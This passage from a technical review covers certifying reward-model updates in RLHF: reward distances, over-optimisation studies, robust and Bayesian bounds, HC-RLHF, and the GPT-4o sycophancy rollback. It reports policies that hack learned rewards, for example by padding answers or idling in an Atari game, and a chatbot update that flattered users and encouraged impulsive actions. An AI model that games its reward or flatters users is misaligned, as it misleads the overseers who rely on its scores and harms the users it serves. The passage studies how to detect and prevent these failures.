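
where D is the distance, ‖A‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which a policy can visit any transition more often than the sampling distribution does. If sampling is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖A‖ × D could be 800,000. The distance would have to be about a millionth before the bound guaranteed anything useful.

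In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object that this bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. Adding 100 to every reward makes ‖A‖ much larger without changing the gap in return between the best and worst policies, which is the largest possible loss. Their own distance, described earlier, gives a bound in terms of this gap. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the equivalent version of their distance.

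These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the new reward model's distance from the true reward is at most the old model's distance plus the distance between the two models. Developers can estimate the distance between the models without human labels, because they can run both on as many responses as they like. If they already had a good bound on the old model's distance from the true reward, the bound after a small refit would be only slightly looser. In practice nobody has such a bound for a chatbot, because it would have to cover responses that the chatbot almost never writes.

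### Accurate reward models can be slow teachers

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training speed depends on reward variance, or how widely the scores differ among the responses the chatbot currently writes.

Suppose a third reward model scores responses a, b and d at 1, 0.999 and 0.998, and scores gibberish that the chatbot almost never writes at 0. Its ranking is perfect, but it hardly distinguishes the responses that come up in training. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy under this model has a true value of 0.941, the same as before training. The best penalised policy under the old model, which is 90% accurate, has a true value of 0.968.

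Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that the better of two reward models for one chatbot can be the worse for another, because the variance depends on what each chatbot writes.

An experiment tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. Five other reward models were trained on different mixtures of data. The one trained entirely on the language model's own responses had a variance of 0.63, and its accuracy was 66% on such responses and 63% on responses from a standard dataset. The one trained only on the standard dataset had a variance of 0.31, and its accuracy was 59% on the language model's responses and 76% on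 the dataset's. Another reward model, built by shrinking the differences between the ground truth's scores, had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11.

After one pass through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate reward model had improved the chatbot much less than more error-prone ones had. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations may not hold in general, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the chatbot.

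For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned models beat training on the ground truth. With longer training, gains from the learned models level off sooner than gains from the ground truth and can reverse. The reward model that does better after a short training run may therefore do worse after a long one.

### What happens when developers keep refitting

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to Wolf and colleagues, larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation, while the size of the policy didn't affect the shape of the curve. These experiments used a single round of training.

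In a four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, refitting the reward model on fresh responses produced better policies. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models 70 million and the gold model 7 billion, and each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy's divergence from the original passed about 200. After four rounds, the policies kept positive scores even at that divergence.

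But the result depended on where each round of training started. When every round began from the original policy, the scores improved each time. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the researchers had refitted the reward model on the policy's own responses. Some of the remaining errors were also not visible in the averages. In every round, once the policy had changed a lot, the spread of scores under the small reward model again moved away from the spread under the gold model.

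Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved both a reward model and the policy trained with it without any new human labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the reward model scores several of the chatbot's responses to each prompt and predicts their average score. It is then trained on the responses that score clearly above or below this prediction. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The researchers then trained new chatbots with the original and improved reward models. The improved model raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, from 51.7% to 54.2%, and the win rate on the harder Arena-Hard test from 30.2% to 33.9%.

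The chatbot's Arena-Hard win rate before any of this training was 31.9%, so training on the original reward model had made it slightly worse on that test. A language model judged all the responses, and the researchers say human judgements would be stronger evidence. A simpler version of the method, which used the actual average score instead of a learned prediction, reduced the reward model's accuracy to about 69%. A test of the prediction claim would have detected this drop before anyone trained a chatbot.

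### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. How well this works depends on how they use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the responses affects which one is kept, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, as Razin and colleagues note.

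*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted their best-of-N performance. Performance after reinforcement learning was harder to predict and also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

When N is small, best-of-N optimises against a reward model less strongly than training does. In the opening example, choosing the best of four responses with the new reward model gives an average value of about 0.955, better than the untrained chatbot's 0.94. With 16 responses, the average falls to 0.85, because d appears at least once in about 15% of the batches. A reward model can therefore do well in a best-of-four test and fail under stronger optimisation.

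*R-Align* (2026) directly measured how accuracy relates to the results of reinforcement learning, using reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. The models' accuracies on the HelpSteer3 benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, and had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained with those models. A score that also required the explanation to be sound had a correlation of 0.95. The narrow range of accuracies makes a correlation harder to detect, and accuracy would probably predict more over a wider range. But an update to a good reward model usually changes its accuracy by only a few points, so developers have to make decisions within a similarly narrow range.

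Reward models can also differ in how easily a policy exploits them, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its scores largely by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, while results on programming tasks differed by less than 1%. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench were generally better, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better Arena-Hard result.

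Better benchmarks may make policy quality easier to predict. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and reinforcement-learning results than other benchmarks' scores do. But even with a correlation of 0.95 across many reward models, some updates that raise the benchmark score will make the policy worse, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that a particular update is an improvement.

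### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 shows that a change in reward signals can pass a company's tests and still make the model worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the company used fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

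Before release, the combined model's results on fixed evaluation datasets generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the old and new versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

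The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions with the chatbot change over time.

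A policy certificate based on user ratings would probably have approved this update, and a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in it. A test of the reward signal's predictions would have had the same weakness if its trusted labels were also thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Certifying each change separately would not have been enough either. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 below a candid one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. Adding one new signal leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery. Developers would have to test the combined model, as OpenAI did, but with a measure that could detect the problem.

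A certificate based on such a measure could have stopped the release. Suppose the old version was sycophantic on 5% of prompts and the new one on 8%, and experts had checked both, allowing an increase of at most one percentage point. The new version would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, whatever the sample size. But a harmless update would have needed a large test to pass. If both versions were sycophantic on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, the new one would need about 5,900 test prompts for an 80% chance of approval.

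OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. A certificate could include the experts' concerns if the company collected their ratings on a random sample of conversations and set a passing mark in advance. It would still cover only the kind of conversation in the sample, so if a chatbot's flattery causes harm over months of use, ratings of single conversations might not detect it.

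## Can improvement be guaranteed while the reward is still uncertain?

Developers who don't trust any single reward model can require a new policy to be no worse than the old one under every reward function consistent with the evidence. If the true reward is among them, the guarantee holds for it too, even though nobody knows which one it is. This applies the earlier idea of robust baseline regret to a set of possible rewards instead of a set of possible environments.

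### Learning from an expert as a game

The idea comes partly from apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task by watching an expert and nobody tells it the reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions. The weights w are unknown, but none is negative and they sum to 1. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. The learner therefore solves

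max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)],

where μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy π collects on average.

The result is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could always find a policy at least as good as the expert for those weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the result when the learner can mix policies at random.

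The result is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. In a driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. An older algorithm that matches the expert's features copied this behaviour. The new algorithm's policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

This improvement was possible because the designers had specified that speed is good and collisions are bad. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. But if they do this for every feature, the value of the game falls to zero. Any change from the expert's feature values is then worse under some permitted reward, so the learner can only imitate the expert.

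The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With three features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 8,600 demonstrations to keep the error below 1 when returns range from −10 to 10.

### Removing rewards from the set

The same reasoning works for any set C of rewards. Let J_r(π) be the performance of policy π under reward r, and let π₀ be the baseline. The largest guaranteed gain is

G(C) = max over π of min over r in C of [J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)].

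Suppose the developers of a customer-support chatbot don't know whether customers want thorough answers (reward a) or quick ones (reward b). They have two candidates:

| Policy | Score under a | Score under b | Worst gain under a and b | Gain under a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline π₀ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| π₁ | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| π₂ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

While both rewards remain plausible, the developers choose π₂, and G is 0.05. If new evidence rules out b, they switch to π₁, and G rises to 0.40.

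As with robust baseline regret, G can never be negative, so if the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is worse than the baseline with probability at most δ. This holds for all policies at once, so developers can search through any number of candidates without a separate safety test. Removing rewards from the set can't lower G, because each policy's worst gain over a smaller set is at least as high as before.

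But suppose customers wanted quick answers, and the developers were wrong to rule out b. Then π₁ scores 0.40, which is 0.10 less than the baseline and 0.15 less than π₂, even though the guaranteed gain was 0.40. Removing more rewards can't correct this mistake. The developers would have to put b back, which would cancel the certificate for π₁.

The guarantee also compares the new policy with the original baseline, not with the policy it replaces. Suppose policy P gains 0.30 under reward a and 0.10 under reward b, while policy Q gains 0.15 under both. The developers had been using P because Q did badly under a third reward, which they have now ruled out. The rule switches to Q because its worst-case gain is higher, but this loses 0.15 if a is the true reward. Developers can avoid such losses by using the current policy as the baseline at each update. They would then keep P, because Q's worst-case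 gain over P is −0.15.

Refitting a reward model replaces one function with another, so it is not usually a removal. For the rule to apply, developers need a set of plausible rewards around each model, and the new set must lie inside the old one. If it doesn't, they can keep only the rewards in both sets. But if each set has a 5% chance of missing the true reward, the overlap can have a 10% chance of missing it.

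### Protecting several known rewards

Sometimes developers know the rewards but not how much weight each should have. A policy that is no worse under each of several rewards is also no worse under any weighted sum of them, as long as no weight is negative. For example, π₂ gains 0.10 under a and 0.05 under b, so it gains 0.075 if each has a weight of 0.5. OpenAI trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals. A chatbot that was no worse on each signal would be no worse however the company changed the weights, though any new signal would need its own check.

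*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to logged data. The user chooses the weights, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum under two constraints. In each state, the policy may change only slightly where data are scarce, and its estimated advantage over the baseline must not be negative for any reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on every reward is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ), where ε limits the size of the change and V_max is the largest possible value. Adding rewards has little effect, because the error margins grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards.

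As with the original SPIBB, the theorem is too weak to explain the method's results. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 10 V_max, but the best and worst policies can differ by at most 2 V_max. In tests on 100 random gridworlds, the method kept its failure rate below the 10% target, although looser limits on change led to more failures. Maximising the weighted sum without protecting the individual rewards failed often, even with plenty of data.

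The researchers also applied the method to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One reward was for survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar condition. These are the estimated results for several policies:

| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
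| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, unprotected | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, both rewards protected | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, both rewards protected | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unprotected policy's survival estimate is doubtful because it relies on treatments with few examples. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in 722 of the 750 patient states. The unprotected policy gave them in 562 of those 722 states, while the protected policy with equal weights gave them in 93.

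The protected policy that aimed only for survival did worse on both measures than the one with equal weights. Protection prevented a loss here, but the algorithm still failed to find a much better policy that met the same constraints. Satija and colleagues caution that all these figures are estimates from old data and that none of the policies is ready for use in hospitals.

### Giving each reward a probability

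A worst-case rule lets a very unlikely reward block an improvement. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving each reward a probability. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) infers these probabilities from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(c × Q), where Q is the best return available after that action and c is a constant that measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions.

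A sampling algorithm then draws rewards according to how probable they are, given the demonstrations. For each reward, the researchers calculate how much worse the policy is than the best policy for that reward. They sort these losses and use a high percentile as the bound. With 1,000 samples and a 95th-percentile bound, they take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, to allow for sampling error.

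The remaining 5% probability of a larger loss is a degree of belief that depends on the starting assumptions about the reward and the expert, unlike the error rate in the certificates of Thomas and colleagues.

The Bayesian bound needs far less data than an older theoretical bound. In random 9 × 9 gridworlds, it averaged about 0.94 with a single demonstration. The older bound was 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match it. The Bayesian bound was correct in 98% of trials, but the conditions were favourable because the demonstrations were perfect and the true rewards came from the range the method assumed.

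In the next experiment, the expert took a random action 20% of the time. With c = 50, which treats the expert as highly reliable, the bounds often understated the true loss. Except for the very lowest values, settings of c up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Developers who fit rewards to human judgements face the same risk if they overestimate how reliable those judgements are.

Ignoring unlikely rewards can also improve the ranking of policies. In a driving task with one demonstration, a worst-case bound ranked a policy that deliberately hit other cars above a safe one. The safe policy favored the right-hand lane, unlike the demonstration, and the worst-case reward heavily penalized this difference. The Bayesian bound ranked the policies correctly.

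*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses the sampled rewards to choose a policy. The method calculates a policy's gain over the expert under each reward, and chooses the policy with the highest average over its worst 5% of gains. Maximising a percentile is NP-hard, but maximising this average is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the average is at least zero, the policy has at least a 95% probability of being no worse than the expert. The expert's own policy always meets this condition because its gain is zero under every reward.

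Comparing a policy with the expert discourages unfamiliar behaviour. In one gridworld, the expert crossed only white squares, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. The policy that maximised its worst gains over the expert avoided red squares. The policy that maximised its worst absolute returns took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a high penalty too. The method also lets users give some weight to the average gain over all rewards, which can make the worst 5% of gains negative. The researchers state that the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to policies that improve in small steps from sampled experience.

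### Bounds from human preferences

The earlier Bayesian method is slow because it has to solve the task again for each reward it considers. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by using ranked demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model. They train a neural network to describe each game screen with 64 features, freeze it, and infer only the weights on those features. A policy's return under any reward is then the weighted sum of its average feature totals, so they need to measure those totals only once. An ordinary laptop could sample 100,000 rewards in about five minutes.

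In the Atari game Beam Rider, the method detected a policy that exploited the learned reward. This policy did nothing and scored zero, but its games lasted so long that its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four normal players. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player. This lower bound reflects a few plausible rewards under which doing nothing had a very low return.

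The results for Breakout were less reassuring. A policy that never released the ball scored zero, but its lower bound was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 for the weakest normal player. A very good policy, which scored 401, had a lower bound of −370 because the best demonstration had scored only 32. Adding one game by each policy to the rankings raised the good policy's bound to 289 and lowered the other's to −13.5.

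This fall shows that the shrinking-set rule doesn't apply to Bayesian bounds. New data can make a bad-case reward more probable without ruling out any other reward, so a policy can pass one month and fail the next. That is the right outcome for a useless policy, but a Bayesian certificate can't be assumed to hold after new preferences arrive.

Developers can choose questions that are likely to change their decision. In the earlier example, ruling out b raises G from 0.05 to 0.40, but ruling out a leaves it at 0.05, because π₂ is still the best choice. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects queries to reduce the high-percentile loss. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds a set of plausible rewards from people's preferences and selects policies using pessimistic estimates of their value. It then looks for a pair of these policies where one plausible reward strongly favours the first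 and another strongly favours the second.

### Recent certificates for learned rewards

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) calculate confidence intervals for a language model's rewards. Their model estimates how reliable different people's judgements are and allows for people who tend to choose the worse answer. They replace ordinary best-of-N sampling with a pessimistic version that picks the response whose reward has the highest lower bound. If one response scores 2.0 with a margin of 0.8 and another scores 1.6 with a margin of 0.1, the pessimistic method picks the second, because its lower bound is 1.5 and the first's is 1.2.

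The intervals are approximate in finite samples, and each one covers a single response. With a two-sided 95% interval, the lower bound is too high about 2.5% of the time. For 16 responses, the chance that at least one lower bound is too high could be as much as 40%, and choosing the response with the highest bound makes it more likely that the chosen bound is too high. A certificate would need bounds that hold for all the responses at once, and it would have to compare the chosen response with the one the old policy would have given.

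Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, consider medical treatment rules. They suppose that the recorded outcome R may overstate the true benefit R\*, but by no more than a known amount U, so R\* ≥ R − U. Their bound covers policies that draw a treatment rule at random from a distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true value ≥ estimated value of (R − U) − K × [(KL + ln(1/δ))/(ηn) + η/8].

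KL is the divergence between the distribution learned from the data and one chosen beforehand, n is the number of patients, and η is a learning rate fixed in advance. K is 3 in a trial that assigns two treatments with equal probability.

Suppose such a trial has 1,000 patients, KL is 2, δ is 5% and η is 0.2. The last term is then about 0.15. If the estimated average outcome is 0.70 and U is 0.10, the true value is at least 0.45. The bound holds for all learned distributions at once, so the researchers can use the same data both to choose a policy and to certify it.

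However, this doesn't certify an improvement over the old treatment rule. Even if the old rule's recorded outcomes average only 0.40, its true value could be above 0.45, because U limits how far the records overstate the benefit but not how far they understate it. Developers would need a separate upper bound on the old rule's true value. They would also need evidence for U, which the theorem assumes.

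Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do compare the new policy with the old one. Their set contains every reward whose correlation with the reward model is ρ on the old policy's behaviour. The reward model's scores are on a scale where the old policy's average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If m is the new policy's average score, then

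true gain ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²),

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The term χ² measures the change in the policy. For a chatbot, it is the average of (new probability/old probability − 1)² over the old policy's responses.

For example, suppose the old chatbot gives four responses equally often, with scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and ρ is 0.9. A policy that always gives the first response has a guaranteed gain of 0.28. A policy that gives the first two responses equally often has the same average score but a guaranteed gain of 0.90. The guarantees differ because the correlation shows only that the first two responses are better on average, and one of them might be much worse than the other.

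If the new policy changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average, the penalty disappears, and any positive correlation guarantees an improvement. This is true even for the previous section's misleading reward model, which ranked the worst response first and had a correlation of 0.19. If developers multiply each response's probability by 1 + 10 × (score − average score), using that model's original scores, the chatbot's true value rises from 0.941 to 0.951, although the worst response becomes about 2.5 times as common. Over-optimisation begins when the policy changes much more than this.

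This set is easier to check than most, because the correlation concerns only the old policy's behaviour. Developers could ask experts to rate a sample of the old chatbot's responses and use a lower confidence bound for ρ. But the theorem doesn't cover responses that the old policy never gives, and the penalty can be very large for those it gives very rarely. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than the one from *Correlated Proxies*, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case.

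### When the true reward is missing from the set

In the chatbot example, the developers considered only thoroughness and speed. Suppose customers actually need candour, under which π₂ scores 0.30 and the baseline 0.50. Then π₂ loses 0.20, even though the calculation guaranteed a gain of at least 0.05. More data can't correct this, because it can only help the developers choose between rewards a and b. They might eventually rule one out and be left with a single wrong reward and no apparent uncertainty.

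Whether developers notice that something is missing from the set of possible rewards depends on how they build it. If they keep every reward that fits people's choices almost as well as the best one, the set will never be empty, even if the best one fits badly. If they instead remove any reward that fails a fixed test on new comparisons, an empty set is a sign that something is missing. The test detects only errors that make the rewards fit the comparisons badly, so it wouldn't reveal that the people choosing prefer flattery.

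Syed and Schapire also allow for the true reward being missing from the set. If the closest reward in the set differs from the true one by at most 0.1 in every state, and γ is 0.9, the guarantee weakens by 2 on the scale from −10 to 10. Developers would need to know the largest difference in any state to use this allowance, and that is as hard to measure as the largest error of an ordinary reward model.

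The problem is harder with neural networks, which have too many parameters for exact Bayesian inference. Brown, Coleman and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, as do Liu, Lu and Sun. These features can come from a network without its last layer. Both methods account for uncertainty in the weights but not in the features. If the features don't distinguish a candid answer from a flattering one, no choice of weights can give the candid one a higher reward. The Atari experiments used only 66 comparisons, all from the same 12 games, to infer 64 weights, so the lower bounds must have depended heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions.

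A common alternative is to train several networks and distrust the reward where they disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces rewards when an ensemble of critics or a group of simulated annotators disagrees, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. But the main theorem proves only that training settles on a stable solution. The method also assumes that the amount of disagreement limits the reward's error, so it can't detect errors the networks share, like those Eisenstein and colleagues found in groups of reward models.

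Adding rewards to the set makes it more likely to contain the true reward, but tends to lower the guaranteed gain. If the set contains the negative of every reward in it, G is zero, as in the driving game with uncertain features. A neural network flexible enough to give any score to an unfamiliar response causes a similar problem, because some plausible reward will always give that response a very low score. To certify a policy that uses such responses, developers have to exclude some rewards by assumption, as Syed and Schapire did when they decided in advance that collisions were bad.

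## What do high-confidence guarantees for language models cover when the cost model is learned?

Many developers would settle for a guarantee that a chatbot's responses are not too harmful, as scored by a learned cost model. This is simpler than a guarantee over a whole set of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, introduced a method that provides it, called high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF). HC-RLHF follows the 2015 method closely, but its guarantee depends on a cost model that developers may later retrain.

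### Training under a pessimistic limit

HC-RLHF builds on *Safe RLHF* (2023), which treats helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Labelers compare pairs of responses on each, and developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements. A higher cost means more harm. Training maximises the average reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, while trying to keep the average cost at or below a threshold τ, normally zero.

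To do this, Safe RLHF subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the threshold and lowers λ while it is below. This pushes the average cost towards the threshold, but the method doesn't check whether the finished chatbot meets it.

HC-RLHF adds a safety margin during training and a test afterwards. It splits the prompts into two sets and trains on the first under a stricter constraint:

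mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of prompts reserved for the safety test, and t is the constant from the t-based bound. The finished chatbot then answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If the upper confidence bound, mean + t × s/√n, is at most τ, the method returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

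Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 3, a batch contains 128 responses, the safety test uses 4,000 prompts, and δ is 10%. To pass the test with τ = 0, the chatbot needs an average cost of about −0.06 or lower. In training, its average cost has to reach −1.49. The training margin is much larger because training compares many versions of the chatbot on the same prompts. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

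As a side effect, the margin makes training penalise responses whose cost is far from the average in either direction, in addition to the ordinary penalty for cost. In this example K is about 0.5, so a response more than two standard deviations less harmful than average would lose reward by becoming even less harmful.

The theorem states that the returned chatbot's expected cost is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short. The method can return an unsafe chatbot only if the chatbot's true expected cost is above the limit while the upper bound is below it. The bound is then below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero and leaves out τ, so it matches the theorem only when τ is zero.)

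The proof assumes that the average cost in the safety test is normally distributed. With 4,000 independent prompts, this is usually a good approximation unless a few responses have extreme costs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it requires costs to lie within known limits, which a cost model's raw scores don't have. If the developers could guarantee a range of −20 to 20, using Hoeffding's inequality would increase the margin in the example from 0.06 to 0.68.

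### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, using τ = 0 and δ = 10%. They ran the method 30 times, each on a resampled training set of 1,000 items, and checked each result on a large held-out dataset. No returned chatbot exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would show no failures about 4% of the time, so zero failures in 30 runs is just enough evidence that the rate is below 10%.

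However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the result is stronger evidence for the training margin than for the test's ability to reject unsafe candidates. A harder experiment would include many candidates just above the limit and count how many passed.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA3.2-3B with five thresholds, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The researchers acknowledge that each result comes from a single trial. HC-RLHF is designed to train toward a target below the threshold, so Safe RLHF might have done as well with a slightly stricter target.

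When the cost model classed both methods' responses as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter limit on harm wouldn't normally make responses more helpful, so something else probably contributed, perhaps HC-RLHF's different reinforcement learning algorithm.

Apart from the cost model, the only evidence about harm comes from comparisons by GPT-4o mini, another language model. On 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's LLaMA response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the chatbots were equally harmful, HC-RLHF would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

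### What the theorem certifies

The guarantee covers the average cost that the learned model assigns to the chatbot's answers, on prompts like those in the test. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for dangerous instructions, and the chatbot's answers to them receive an average cost of 6, while its other answers average −1. The overall average is −0.93, so the chatbot passes easily even though it answers the dangerous prompts badly. If more than one in seven prompts are later dangerous, the average rises above zero. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes a stable mix of prompts, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

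A limit on the whole distribution of costs would address the first of these problems better than a limit on the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a later method of this kind, also by Chittepu and colleagues, but it too needs a cost function.

The safety test also can't detect over-optimisation, because it uses the same cost model as training. If that model assigns too low a cost to polite but dangerous answers, it will do so on new prompts too.

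### A cost model has no natural zero

The threshold of zero is also arbitrary. HC-RLHF fits its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a chatbot has an average cost of −0.30 under cost model A, with a standard error of 0.03. At δ = 5% the upper bound is −0.25, so the chatbot passes. The developers retrain the cost model, and the new model, B, gives every response a cost 0.40 higher. B ranks all responses as A did and fits the comparisons equally well, but the chatbot's average cost is now +0.10, so it fails. If B's costs were lower than A's instead, a chatbot that failed under A could pass.

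Safe RLHF's original cost model largely avoids this. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, labelers also mark each response as safe or unsafe, and the loss includes a second part:

−log σ(s × c(x,y)), where s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

If an unsafe response has a cost of 2, this penalty is 0.13. Lowering every cost by 5 leaves the Bradley–Terry part unchanged but raises this penalty to 3.05, so training discourages the shift. Chittepu and colleagues dropped this second part because, as they describe it, it artificially inflates the costs of harmful responses and deflates those of harmless ones. The second part does stretch the scale, but it also ties a cost of zero to people's judgements. Without it, their finding that about 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

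Even when zero is anchored, it is a lenient threshold. With the second part of the loss, σ(c) is roughly the predicted probability that a labeler will call a response unsafe. A chatbot whose responses all have a cost of −0.3 would meet the threshold, even though the model predicts that labelers would call 43% of them unsafe.

Developers can avoid relying on the cost model's zero point by certifying the difference in cost between the old and new chatbots on the same prompts, because any constant the model adds to both scores cancels. This compares the new chatbot directly with the baseline, which HC-RLHF's fixed limit doesn't do. The certificate can still be wrong if the cost model underrates mistakes particular to the new chatbot, and it can't show that either chatbot is acceptable.

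### Correcting the cost model with a human audit

People could rate all 4,000 responses in the safety test, but this would be expensive. A cheaper approach is to have them rate a random sample and use it to estimate the cost model's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to turn this into a valid confidence interval without any assumptions about the model that supplies the scores. For an average, the estimate is

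(average model score on all N responses) + (average of human rating − model score on n audited responses).

The first part is precise but possibly biased, and the second corrects the bias.

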